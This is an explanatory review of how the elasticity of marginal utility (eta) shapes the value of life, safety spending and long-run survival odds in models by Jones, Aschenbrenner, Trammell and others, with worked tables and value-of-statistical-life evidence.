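# Eta in economic models of existential risk, growth and AI safety spending

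## How eta sets the value of a year of life

The elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption, which many economists write as η (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. Economists use it to study saving, insurance and climate policy. It also strongly influences a small group of models that weigh economic growth against the risk of mass death or human extinction.

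Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built several of these models. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he asked whether a society should keep growing when some new technologies save lives and others threaten them. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asked the same about advanced AI, which could raise living standards enormously but might also kill everyone. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner studied whether faster growth makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely in the long run. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

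Most of these models have a planner, an imagined decision maker who allocates all of society's resources to maximise expected discounted utility, in which later years count for less. The planner can often get more safety only by giving up consumption, so needs a rate of exchange between the two. That rate is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Eta determines how this value changes as society grows richer.

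### Utility and its ceiling

Utility is a measure of how well off a person is. In these models it depends only on consumption (c), the goods and services a person uses in a year. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra utility from a little more consumption, and it falls as consumption rises. An early draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) gives the example of a person who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack, and would gain little from having it for breakfast as well. That person would gain more from an extra day of life on which to eat that well.

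Eta is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. If η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If η is 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and if η is 3, to an eighth.

The standard utility function with a constant η goes by the name of CRRA, for "constant relative risk aversion":

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), when η is not 1

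u(c) = ū + log c, when η = 1

Here log is the natural logarithm and ū is a constant. The constant makes no difference in an ordinary problem about saving or investment, because it adds the same amount to every option, but it matters when one of the options is death.

Utility has no natural zero, so a modeller can assign any value to death. Jones assigns it zero, so life is worth living only if its utility is positive. But when η is above 1, the term c^(1−η)/(1−η) is negative at every level of consumption (for η = 2, it is −1/c). Without an added constant, death would have higher utility than life for everyone, however rich. Adding a large enough constant ū corrects this.

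The same negative term puts a ceiling on utility. As consumption grows without limit, −1/c shrinks towards zero and utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. Utility has a ceiling for every η above 1. When η is 1 or less, utility can grow without limit as consumption rises, although it grows slowly in the logarithmic case.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead write the function as (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η). Growiec and Prettner (2025) do the same in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of how much extinction risk from AI a planner would tolerate. Both papers measure consumption in multiples of the level at which life is no better than death, and the ceiling becomes 1/(η−1). For η of 1 or more, this version describes the same preferences as Jones's, in different units.

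### The value of a year of life

A year of life at consumption c brings utility u(c). Dividing by marginal utility converts that into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses it in years of consumption. The result is the value-of-life ratio, v:

v = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

For the CRRA function u′(c) is c^(−η), so the denominator is c^(1−η). Carrying out the division gives

v = ū·c^(η−1) + 1/(1−η), when η is not 1

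v = ū + log c, when η = 1

The ratio v is normally greater than 1. The working paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) compares the gap to consumer surplus, because u(c) includes the high value of the first dollars, which keep a person fed and housed, while u′(c)c values every dollar at the low value of the last one. If every dollar were worth the same and ū were zero, v would be exactly 1.

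When η is above 1, the first term of the formula grows as a power of consumption. When η equals 1, v grows only with the logarithm of consumption. When η is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the first term shrinks toward zero as consumption grows and v approaches 1/(1−η), or equals it from the start if ū is zero. The dollar value of a year of life grows in proportion to consumption if v is constant, and faster than consumption if v is rising.

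The original papers use different notation. Jones writes γ for η in both *Life and Growth* and *The A.I. Dilemma*, as do Trammell and Aschenbrenner, while Growiec and Prettner write θ. Jones also uses the letter η for other quantities. In the 2010 draft, it is the elasticity of utility itself, which is 1/v. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), it is the percentage fall in extinction risk from a 1% rise in safety spending, and θ is the elasticity of marginal utility.

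### Fitting the formula to the United States

Economists estimate ū in the formula from what people give up for safety. Suppose workers require an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 annual chance of dying on the job. Across 10,000 workers, that comes to $10 million for one additional expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, or VSL.

In the 2023 working paper, Jones uses a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes each year worth about $250,000. Dividing that by consumption per person, which is about $40,000, gives a v of roughly 6.

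Other papers use lower figures. *Population and Welfare* (2025), which Jones wrote with Adhami, Bils and others, starts from the $7.4 million at which the US Environmental Protection Agency values a life, in 2006 prices. Spreading that over 40 years and dividing by consumption of $38,000 gives 4.87. Jones's 2025 paper keeps the $10 million but puts consumption at $56,000, which would give about 4.5 by the same method. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calibrate their simulation to 4, partly because they have countries besides the United States in mind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which takes its moral assumptions from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combines log utility with a year of life worth 2 log points, so v is 2 today. Six is therefore at the high end, and a planner who adopts it will be more cautious than one who adopts 2 or 4.

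Once we know v at one level of consumption, we can use the formula to calculate it at any other. The table shows the results for three values of η, with today's American consumption set to c = 1 and v set to 6 at that level. Jones reports the ū of 7 for η = 2. The figures for doubled consumption are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper.

| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
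| ū | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| v today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| v when consumption doubles | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Value of a year of life today | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Value of a year of life when consumption doubles | $535,000 | $1.04 million | $2.04 million |

The three columns give the same value for the present, but they differ by a factor of almost four once consumption has doubled, which takes about 35 years at 2% growth.

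Utility today is also close to the ceiling. It is 6 in every column, because c = 1. With η = 2 the ceiling is 7, so the average American already has 86% of the maximum utility that consumption can provide. With η = 3 the share is 92%.

The logarithmic column implies that v rose much more gradually. Adhami and colleagues use log utility to calculate v for the United States, and find that it rose from slightly below 2 in 1820 to nearly 5 in 2019. Their average across 101 countries in 2019 is 2.7. They calculate these values from the formula, anchored to a single US figure for 2006, because well-identified VSL estimates for other countries and periods are scarce.

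The formula is less reliable at low incomes, because for any η of 1 or more it implies a level of consumption below which utility is negative and death is preferable. Jones (2013), in a later draft of *Life and Growth*, remarks that this level is very low for plausible parameter values and can be ignored. That is true with log utility, where the break-even point is about $100 a year if v is 6 at $40,000. With η = 2 it rises to about $5,700, and with η = 3 to about $11,000, and it is hard to believe that everyone living on less than that would be better off dead. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, a blog post on measuring how fast well-being has grown, assumes a break-even point of $1,000 a year and considers this cautious for that purpose. The problem has a limited effect on models that start at American living standards and have consumption grow from there, but it is a reason not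 to apply the formula with a high η to poor countries.

### Small gambles and large ones

The simplest use of v is to price a small risk. In the 2013 draft Jones imagines a person who can do research that will probably raise consumption by a fraction g, but has a probability π of killing the researcher. For small changes, the research is worth doing if

g > π/(1−π) × v

With a 1% chance of death and v at 6, consumption must rise by about 6% to compensate. *The A.I. Dilemma* extends the reasoning to a whole population facing extinction, where the loss is everyone's entire future and the gain is a permanent rise in consumption for everyone who survives. The number of people and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel, and a 1% risk of extinction still requires a permanent rise of about 6%.

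Eta does not appear in this rule. Once the VSL evidence has fixed v at 6, planners with η = 1 and η = 3 put practically the same price on a small risk today. Someone who thinks the price should be 2% disagrees about v, and changing η would not resolve that disagreement.

The rule assumes that a 1% chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of 1% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise, and that their view could justify more caution.

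The rule is also an approximation, because it treats each extra dollar of the gain as worth as much as the first. This hardly matters for a 1% risk, where the exact required gains are 6.2%, 6.5% and 6.7% for η of 1, 2 and 3. It matters much more for a 10% risk. The rule gives a required gain of 67%, but the exact figure is 95% with η = 1 and 200% with η = 2. With η = 3 no gain is large enough, since a 90% chance of the maximum utility of 6.5 is worth 5.85, which is less than the 6 people already have. This is why η has a strong effect on how much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for the very large gains that AI might bring.

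Eta also affects how much more consumption a planner needs to accept a small extinction risk as people grow richer. Suppose consumption has doubled and a planner can raise it by a further 10% at a 1% risk of extinction. All three planners would have accepted this gamble at today's consumption. After the doubling, the planner with η = 1 needs a gain of about 7% and still accepts, but the planner with η = 2 needs about 15% and refuses. The planner with η = 3 also refuses, because they need about 44%. That is well above the 26% that the approximate rule gives, because utility is by then so close to its ceiling.

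### Three properties in one number

The CRRA function uses η for three things that can differ: how averse people are to financial risk, how unwilling they are to shift consumption between periods, and how quickly more consumption stops making life better.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares decisions over time in several sciences, gives formulas in which η plays the first two of these roles. Uncertainty lowers the effective growth rate of a reward by ησ²/2, where σ measures how widely the reward fluctuates. If σ is 20% and η is 2, this lowers annual growth by four percentage points. In the standard rule for saving, η multiplies the growth rate of consumption. If η is again 2, people who expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year will save only if the return exceeds their rate of impatience by four percentage points, because the money will reach them when they are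 richer and need it less.

Neither kind of behaviour involves a risk to life, but the growth models use the same η in the formula for v, where it determines how much a richer society would pay to survive. Growiec and Prettner, who use CRRA themselves, ask for "due caution" here. They write that it is not obvious how an individual's wish to smooth consumption over time relates to prudence about human extinction.

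Trammell argues that we can't infer how fast utility is growing relative to death from people's financial choices. Their attitudes to risk show how utility curves with consumption at one moment, and their saving shows how marginal utility compares between moments, but two people whose utility grows at very different rates could save and invest identically. New products are one reason these choices may be a poor guide to utility growth. Trammell expects that a typical person would prefer enough of the goods on sale in London in 2025 to unlimited quantities of those on sale there in 1500. Extra money may lose its value quickly when the set of goods is fixed, but much more slowly over decades in which new goods keep arriving. If so, a high η estimated from investment choices would exaggerate how fast v rises with growth. Trammell adds that some new goods might raise marginal utility by more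 than they raise utility, in which case the dollar value people place on their lives would fall.

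## When growing wealth shifts resources to safety

Jones's *Life and Growth* has two models with different thresholds for η. In the first, people can become safer only by growing more slowly, and growth eventually stops if η is 1 or more. In the second, people can also invent things that save lives, and an η slightly above 1 is not enough to shift resources towards safety.

### Growth as Russian roulette

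Jones calls the first model a "Russian roulette" theory of growth. Most new ideas raise consumption, but occasionally one kills a large number of people. In the 2011 working paper, Jones treats this as a choice of speed. People live for two periods, and each generation chooses a growth rate g while young. If consumption starts at c₀, it reaches c = c₀(1 + g) in the second period. The chance of surviving to enjoy it is e^(−δg), where δ measures how much mortality comes with faster growth. The best growth rate satisfies the first-order condition

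u′(c)·c₀ = δ·u(c)

The left side is the benefit of growing slightly faster, and the right side is the cost of being slightly less likely to be alive. Using the value-of-life ratio v from the previous section, we can rewrite the condition as

1 + g = 1/(δv)

The more valuable life is relative to consumption, the more slowly people choose to grow.

When η is below 1, v settles at 1/(1−η) and growth continues indefinitely. Jones gives an example with η = 1/2 and δ = 1/10, in which consumption rises fivefold each generation, but the survival formula implies that about a third of each generation dies before the second period.

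When η is 1 or more, v keeps rising with consumption, and growth stops once v reaches 1/δ. Utility doesn't need a ceiling for this to happen, since log utility has none and growth still stops. But η has a large effect on when it stops. Suppose δ is 1/10 and v is 6 today. Consumption then levels off at 27% above today's level if η is 3, at 57% above it if η is 2, and at about 55 times today's level if η is 1. (These three figures follow from the formula and are not in the paper.)

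The death rate in this model can describe separate deaths or a single catastrophe that kills everyone. In the second case, a society with η below 1 keeps growing until the catastrophe happens, and it eventually happens with probability one. A society with η of 1 or more stops taking the risk and survives forever if the catastrophe hasn't happened by then.

In the 2013 draft, Jones replaces the choice of speed with a choice between doing research and stopping. Each generation applies the rule for small gambles from the previous section, and research again ends once v is high enough. The prediction that consumption levels off is less robust, because if mortality rises more than proportionally with growth, slow growth is very safe and consumption can keep rising forever at an ever slower rate.

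### When research can also save lives

The roulette model leaves out life-saving goods such as vaccines, airbags and pollution scrubbers. Jones's second model adds a sector that produces them, alongside one that produces consumption goods. Researchers develop ideas for one sector or the other, and workers use those ideas to make goods. Jones gives both sectors the same technology, so any difference in how they grow comes from what people want.

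Life-saving goods per person (h) reduce the mortality rate (m):

m = h^(−β)

The exponent β is the safety elasticity. If β is 0.25, a 1% increase in life-saving goods reduces mortality by about 0.25%.

If the shares of researchers and workers in each sector stay fixed, consumption and life-saving goods both grow at the same rate, which Jones calls the feasible rate. Mortality falls towards zero. A planner does not keep the shares fixed, however, but divides workers according to the condition

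(workers in life-saving) / (workers in consumption) = β × m × (value of a life ÷ yearly consumption)

Here the value of a life covers all the years a person can expect to live. In the long run, the ratio of this value to yearly consumption grows at the same rate as v. The split of researchers depends on the same product of mortality and the value of life.

Jones describes the result as a race between two effects. As life-saving technology improves, fewer deaths remain to prevent, which is a reason to move people out of life-saving work. But each life also becomes more valuable relative to consumption, which favors moving people in. When both kinds of goods grow at the feasible rate, mortality falls at β times that rate, and the value of life relative to consumption eventually rises at η − 1 times that rate. The second effect outweighs the first only if η − 1 is greater than β.

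Suppose β is 0.25 and both kinds of goods double. Mortality then falls by 16%. If η is 1.5, the value of life relative to consumption rises by 41% in the long run, so the ratio of life-saving workers to consumption workers rises by 19%. If η is 1.1, the value of life rises by only 7%, and the ratio falls by 10%.

There are therefore three possible outcomes:

- If η is above 1 + β, the safety share (the fraction of workers and researchers in the life-saving sector) rises towards one. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could.
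- If η is exactly 1 + β, the safety share settles between zero and one, and both sectors grow at the feasible rate.
- If η is below 1 + β, the safety share falls towards zero. Consumption grows at the feasible rate and life-saving goods grow more slowly.

The third outcome includes values of η between 1 and 1 + β. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, but the planner assigns a shrinking share of people to protecting it because the number of preventable deaths falls faster than the value of life rises. Life-saving goods per person still increase. An η above 1 therefore does not always raise the share of resources devoted to safety in this model, although it is commonly said to mean more safety spending.

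The threshold for eta is lower in the roulette model because mortality there depends on the growth rate itself. Past discoveries don't make the next one safer, so the only protection is slower growth. Jones regards the two models as complementary and concludes that the form a slowdown takes depends on details economists know little about.

### The growth drag

When η is above 1 + β, consumption grows at a fraction of its feasible rate. Jones calls the shortfall the growth drag. The fraction is

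[1 + β(1 + x)] / [1 + (η − 1)(1 + x)]

where x is the feasible growth rate divided by the growth rate of the population. Jones considers values of x from 0.5 to 2 plausible. The table gives long-run consumption growth as a percentage of the feasible rate.

| x | β = 0.25, η = 1.5 | β = 0.25, η = 2 | β = 0.10, η = 1.5 | β = 0.10, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 55% | 66% | 46% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
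| 2 | 70% | 44% | 52% | 33% |

The figures come from the 2011 working paper, and Jones kept all of them in the April 2013 version. According to the version history in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, that was the last revision before the *Journal of Political Economy* published the article in 2016.

If the feasible growth rate of consumption is 2% a year, consumption growing at that rate would be about 7.2 times its starting level after a century. At 75% of the feasible rate it would be 4.4 times its starting level, and at 50% it would be 2.7 times.

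The drag applies to consumption but not to GDP, which also counts life-saving goods. GDP per person still grows at the feasible rate in the long run, but life-saving goods make up a growing share of it.

These are also long-run results, and the path towards them can take centuries. Jones simulates one path with η at 2.70 and β at 0.60, chosen so that the model roughly matches the present US economy. On this path, consumption growth falls from 1.6% a year today to 1.3%, while the feasible rate is 3.2%. Jones presents this as an illustration, not a forecast. The β of 0.60 is more than twice the estimates from health data.

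### Evidence from health

In the second model, how high η must be for the safety share to rise in the long run depends on β. US mortality, adjusted for age, fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007, while real health spending rose by 4.1% a year. If spending caused the whole decline, β would be 1.2/4.1, or about 0.29. Jones treats this as an upper bound because other things also reduced mortality. Hall and Jones (2007) allowed for other causes and found values between 0.10 and 0.25 for people aged 20 to 80. These values put the threshold for η at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The estimates come from medicine, and β could be quite different for protection against pandemics or nuclear war.

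In the model, researchers also move towards life-saving work if η is high enough. Jones estimates that health's share of US research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. Across eight rich countries, including the United States, it rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. The share of US patents that covered drugs and medical equipment rose from about 4% in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999.

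US health spending shows the same trend, rising from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to more than 17%, according to NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2013). Hall and Jones explain the rise by the falling value of extra consumption, and project that the best share of GDP for the United States to spend on health will probably exceed 30% by mid-century.

This evidence fits an η above 1 + β, but it also fits other explanations. Health spending may have grown for unrelated reasons, and research may have grown in response. A 2004 model by Jones reproduces the rise in US health spending by combining new treatments with a public programme like Medicare, which pays for elderly people's care. The health sector is also a poor match for the life-saving sector in the model, since it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads and fences around swimming pools. The data also come from an economy with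 subsidies, insurance and market failures, whereas the model describes what a planner should do.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used changes in oil prices to study how local incomes affect hospital spending in the southern United States. They found that a 1% rise in income increased hospital spending by only 0.7%, so hospital care would take up a smaller share of the budget as people get richer. Jones replies that these income changes were temporary and local, so they may be weak evidence about the effects of decades of national growth.

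### Estimates of eta from markets

Jones also looks at direct estimates of η. In research on asset prices and labour supply, values above 1 are reasonable and values above 1.5 are common. Evidence from saving is more divided. In the standard model, when interest rates change, people with a high η shift little consumption from one year to another. Work by Robert Hall and several later studies found little shifting, which implies an η above 1.3. Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio (2003) and Gruber (2006) found enough shifting to put η below 1.

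Even if these studies agreed, they would still face Trammell's objection that financial choices may not show how fast survival becomes more valuable as people get richer. Studies of how the VSL changes with income provide more direct evidence.

### How fast the value of life rises with income

The dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c). Taking logs and differentiating with respect to log c gives its elasticity, the percentage by which it rises when consumption rises by 1%:

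c·u′(c)/u(c) − c·u″(c)/u′(c) = 1/v + η

We can estimate η by subtracting 1/v from the income elasticity of the VSL, if the VSL moves in proportion to the value of a year of life and consumption moves in proportion to income. This derivation is not in Jones's papers, but it follows from the definitions of v and η. If v is 6, an income elasticity of 1 implies an η of about 0.83, and an elasticity of 2 implies about 1.83. If v is 4, both values of η are about 0.08 lower.

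Researchers have mostly estimated this elasticity by comparing different groups of people. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy) reviewed more than 60 studies of the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs and found an elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) later put it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found a similar pattern in surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety, and estimated 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

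Studies that follow one population over time suit growth models better, but there are few of them. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a chapter of a 2025 review of VSL research worldwide, summarises several. Costa and Kahn used US wages from 1940 to 1980 and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0. Hammitt and colleagues compared surveys in China from 2005 and 2016 and found an elasticity of 3. Alberini and Ščasný repeated a Czech survey after five years and found an elasticity of about 0.77.

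Jones relied on Costa and Kahn and on a 2000 study by Hammitt, Liu and Liu, which both suggested that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises about twice as fast as income. The evidence from the second study now looks weaker. In 2022, Hammitt and colleagues analysed Taiwanese wages from 1982 to 1997 and found elasticities between 2 and 5 when they attributed the whole rise in the VSL to income. But a worker's measured VSL also depends on which job they choose from those open to them. Correcting for this lowered the estimates to between 0.65 and 0.91.

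| Evidence | Income elasticity of the VSL | η if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Aldy, across studies | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| Viscusi and Masterman, United States | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.33 to 0.53 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, richer countries | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Costa and Kahn, United States over time | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.33 to 1.83 |
| Hammitt and colleagues, China over time | 3 | 2.83 |
| Hammitt and colleagues, Taiwan, uncorrected | 2 to 5 | 1.83 to 4.83 |
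| Hammitt and colleagues, Taiwan, corrected | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| Alberini and Ščasný, Czech Republic over time | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The last column is only a rough guide for countries other than the United States, because v may be well below 6 there. The long-run studies assume that people's attitudes to safety stay the same. If the Chinese public became more worried about safety for reasons unrelated to income, the figure of 3 is too high.

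The OECD estimated the elasticity from 3,870 VSL figures covering 49 countries. Four of its five models give a value between 1.0 and 1.14. The fifth uses only changes over time within countries, and gives 1.62 in the results table but 1.4 in the text. Its confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 4.8, which includes every estimate above except the top of the uncorrected range for Taiwan. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to use 1 both across countries and over time. It suggests testing 0.5 when adjusting figures between rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) provides interim values for health policy, but they rely on extrapolation and do not settle the question.

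If the elasticity were 1, v would stay constant as people got richer. In the roulette model, growth would then never stop. In the second model, the safety share would fall, because mortality would decline with no rise in v to offset it. If Costa and Kahn are right, v rises quickly enough to shift resources to safety for any β in the range that Hall and Jones found.

Estimates of the elasticity of the value of a life-year are just above 1 in poorer countries and near 0.55 in rich ones. No single η can account for this whole pattern, because with CRRA utility the elasticity can approach 1 as people get richer but cannot fall from above 1 to below it. The pattern therefore conflicts with CRRA utility, unless it comes from differences between the studies.

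The 1/v term also means that the safety share can rise for a long time before it falls. Whether the share rises today depends on whether the elasticity of the value of a life-year exceeds 1 + β, while in the very long run η alone must exceed 1 + β for the share to keep rising. With log utility and v at 6, the elasticity today is 1.17. If β is 0.10 and both sectors grow at about the same rate, the safety share rises until v reaches 10. By then consumption is about 55 times today's level, which would take roughly 200 years at 2% growth.

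## When growing wealth makes long-run survival possible

Jones's second model deals with individual deaths. In a 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, adapted it to dangers that could end civilisation in a single event. In his version, the important quantity is the long-run survival probability, the chance that no man-made existential catastrophe ever happens.

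### A risk that grows with the economy

Aschenbrenner made two changes to Jones's model. First, consumption creates risk, because the technologies behind modern living standards also make extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI possible. Second, risk depends on totals for the whole economy rather than amounts per person, just as the danger of a nuclear winter depends on how many weapons exist.

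Both changes appear in the equation for the hazard rate, the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet:

hazard rate = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is total consumption and H is the total supply of safety goods, such as pollution controls, arms treaties and secure laboratories. The safety elasticity β has the same meaning as before. The new exponent ε is the consumption elasticity of risk. If ε is 0.4, a 1% rise in total consumption raises the hazard rate by about 0.4%.

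Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rates for all future years add up to a finite total. The survival probability is then e^(−total). A hazard rate that stays at 0.1% a year forever has an infinite total, so catastrophe is certain, though it takes 1,000 years on average. The hazard rate must therefore fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

If the safety share stays fixed, C and H grow at the same rate, and the hazard rate grows at (ε − β) times that rate. It falls to zero if ε is below β and grows without limit if ε is above β. A planner can improve on this by moving people between the two sectors. Aschenbrenner's long-run results for the planner are as follows.

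| | η of 1 or less | η above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Safety share falls; survival possible | Safety share rises if η is high enough; survival possible |
| ε moderately above β | Safety share rises; catastrophe certain | Safety share rises; survival possible |
| ε far above β | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

When ε is below β, growth makes the world safer and η affects only the safety share. The share rises if η exceeds 1 + (β − ε)(1 + 1/x), where x is again the ratio of feasible growth to population growth. With β at 0.3, ε at 0.2 and x at 1, the threshold is 1.2, so a planner with an η of 1.1 moves people out of safety work, but the hazard rate still falls to zero.

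When ε is moderately above β, the planner moves people into safety work whatever η is, because a rising hazard rate makes safety work more valuable even if the value-of-life ratio v stays constant. With η below 1, the planner moves them only fast enough to hold the hazard rate steady. With η equal to 1, the hazard rate falls, but too slowly for its sum over all time to be finite. With η above 1, v keeps rising, and the hazard rate eventually falls at a rate of η − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person.

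The hopeless case begins when (ε − β)/β exceeds x. Total consumption has to grow at least as fast as the population, or people end up with lives worse than death. Above this threshold, that growth alone raises the hazard rate faster than safety goods can lower it, even if almost everyone works on safety.

In the middle case, safety takes a growing share of resources at any η, and an η above 1 makes that share grow fast enough for humanity to have a chance of long-run survival. The common summary that an η above 1 means more safety spending is therefore wrong for this case.

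Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably above β. The risk of catastrophe seems to have risen over the past century, even though the share of output going to safety has apparently risen too, since almost nobody worked on such risks a century or two ago. But Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending, and this argument doesn't show how far ε is above β. Jones's range for x runs from 0.5 to 2. With β at 0.3, catastrophe becomes certain once ε exceeds 0.45 if x is 0.5, or 0.9 if x is 2.

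### Risk that rises and then falls

Aschenbrenner simulated the middle case with η at 1.5, ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, a discount rate of 2% and population growth of 1% a year. The other parameters make the model's present roughly resemble today's economy, with v at about 4, consumption per person growing by about 1% a year, and 95% of workers producing consumption goods. The hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year, which is a benchmark rather than a measurement. Many economists have taken it from Nicholas Stern's review of climate change.

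The hazard rate follows an inverted U. It starts low, is still rising today, and keeps rising for some time after people begin to move into safety work. Eventually safety goods outpace the growing danger and the hazard rate falls towards zero. According to Aschenbrenner's formulas, if the feasible growth rate were 2%, consumption per person would grow by about 0.56% a year in the long run and the hazard rate would fall by about 0.28% a year.

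Economists call such an inverted U a Kuznets curve, and some have found one for pollution. In both cases the curve turns down once people are rich enough to value extra protection more than extra consumption.

Aschenbrenner presents the simulation as an illustration and reports the same general shape for other parameter values. These numbers come from the September 2019 draft. The 2020 version reports the same inverted U and also concludes that faster growth improves the odds of long-run survival.

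### Is consumption the source of the danger?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, considers this probably the best argument that today's danger is temporary, but doubts the hazard equation's use of consumption. People who worry most about extinction mainly fear advanced AI and engineered pathogens. Those risks grow with technology, and a society could become more exposed to them without consuming more. Technology can't simply replace consumption in the equation, because it is an input to production in Aschenbrenner's model and the proofs may not carry over.

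Safety technology can also be dangerous, as in Thorstad's example of a system for deflecting asteroids. More labour with today's technology cannot stop a large asteroid, so full protection requires new research. But mining companies and armed forces would probably use the same technology, and could be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced the model in their December 2024 paper, and say that the new one is robust to Thorstad's criticism. Potential consumption equals the level of technology, A, which grows at a constant rate g. The planner lets people keep a share s of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

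hazard rate = constant × A^a × s^b

The exponent a measures how strongly technology raises risk, and b measures how strongly risk responds to the share kept. (The paper calls these α and β, but its β is not the safety elasticity above.) With a = 1 and b = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving the share kept cuts the rate to a quarter.

This deals with the point about consumption, because better technology now raises the risk directly, but it deals less well with the asteroid example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is greater than a, so society can always hold consumption constant, put all the gains from new technology into safety, and end up safer. That assumption fails if safety measures are dangerous enough themselves, and catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero.

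### Why survival requires an eta above 1

At first the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner begins to sacrifice consumption and keeps two quantities equal:

C^(1−η) = b × hazard rate × V

The left side is the utility gained from a proportional increase in consumption. The right side is the harm from the extra risk, where V is the expected discounted value of civilisation's future. If C and V are known, the equation gives the hazard rate.

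- If η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V levels off. C^(1−η) shrinks exponentially as consumption grows, and the hazard rate shrinks with it. The total is finite and survival is possible.
- If η is exactly 1, C^(1−η) is always 1, but V grows in a straight line because the logarithm of consumption does. The hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time.
- If η is below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1−η), so the hazard rate settles at a positive constant and catastrophe is certain.

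A hazard rate of 1/t falls towards zero, but its total over time is infinite. The years from 100 to 200 add about 0.69 to the total, and so do the years from 200 to 400. The chance that civilisation has survived therefore halves each time t doubles.

For an η above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls each year by

(b − a)(η − 1) / (b + η − 1) × g

The table gives this rate for a = 1, b = 2 and 2% growth. The last column is the survival probability if the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and falls at the long-run rate from then on. The figures are calculated from the formula and are not in the paper.

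| η | Annual fall in the hazard rate | Years for it to halve | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10% | 730 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 0.40% | 170 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 100 | 86% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 70 | 90% |

Raising η from 1.1 to 1.5 more than doubles the chance of survival, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only four percentage points. An η barely above 1 makes survival possible, but the hazard rate falls so slowly that catastrophe is still more likely than not.

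As in Aschenbrenner's middle case, the safety share rises towards one whatever η is. With these parameters, the share of potential consumption that people keep eventually falls by 1% a year if η is 1 or less, which leaves catastrophe certain, and by 1.2% a year if η is 1.5, which is fast enough to make survival possible.

The threshold also depends on technology growing exponentially. If technology grew only as the cube of time, η would have to exceed 2 for survival to be possible with the same a and b. If technology stopped growing, no η would be high enough. A more patient planner accepts less risk at every stage once the sacrifices begin, but the discount rate does not affect the threshold or the long-run rate of decline.

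Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with an η of 1.5, the same a, b and growth rate, and a discount rate of 2%. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is about 0.1% today and peaks around 2049, and the probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. That is lower than the 78% in the table because the risk has not yet begun to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the planner's inaction until the peak is unappealing. Making the first safety measures more effective removes this feature without changing the long-run results.

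### What faster growth does to the odds

If the danger comes from having risky technologies, faster progress reduces the risk from each dangerous level of technology, because society has to pass through the same levels anyway but spends less time at each. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the effect of a setback with a shock that returns the world to 1924. The risk may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

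In their simulation, a sudden leap in technology worth ten years of growth raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard rate jumps at first, but humanity avoids the risk it would have faced during the ten skipped years. That risk is about 1.1%, and it does not depend on η as long as the planner would have made no sacrifices during those years. The value of η matters more for a lasting acceleration, because a planner who expects a better future may become more careful before it arrives.

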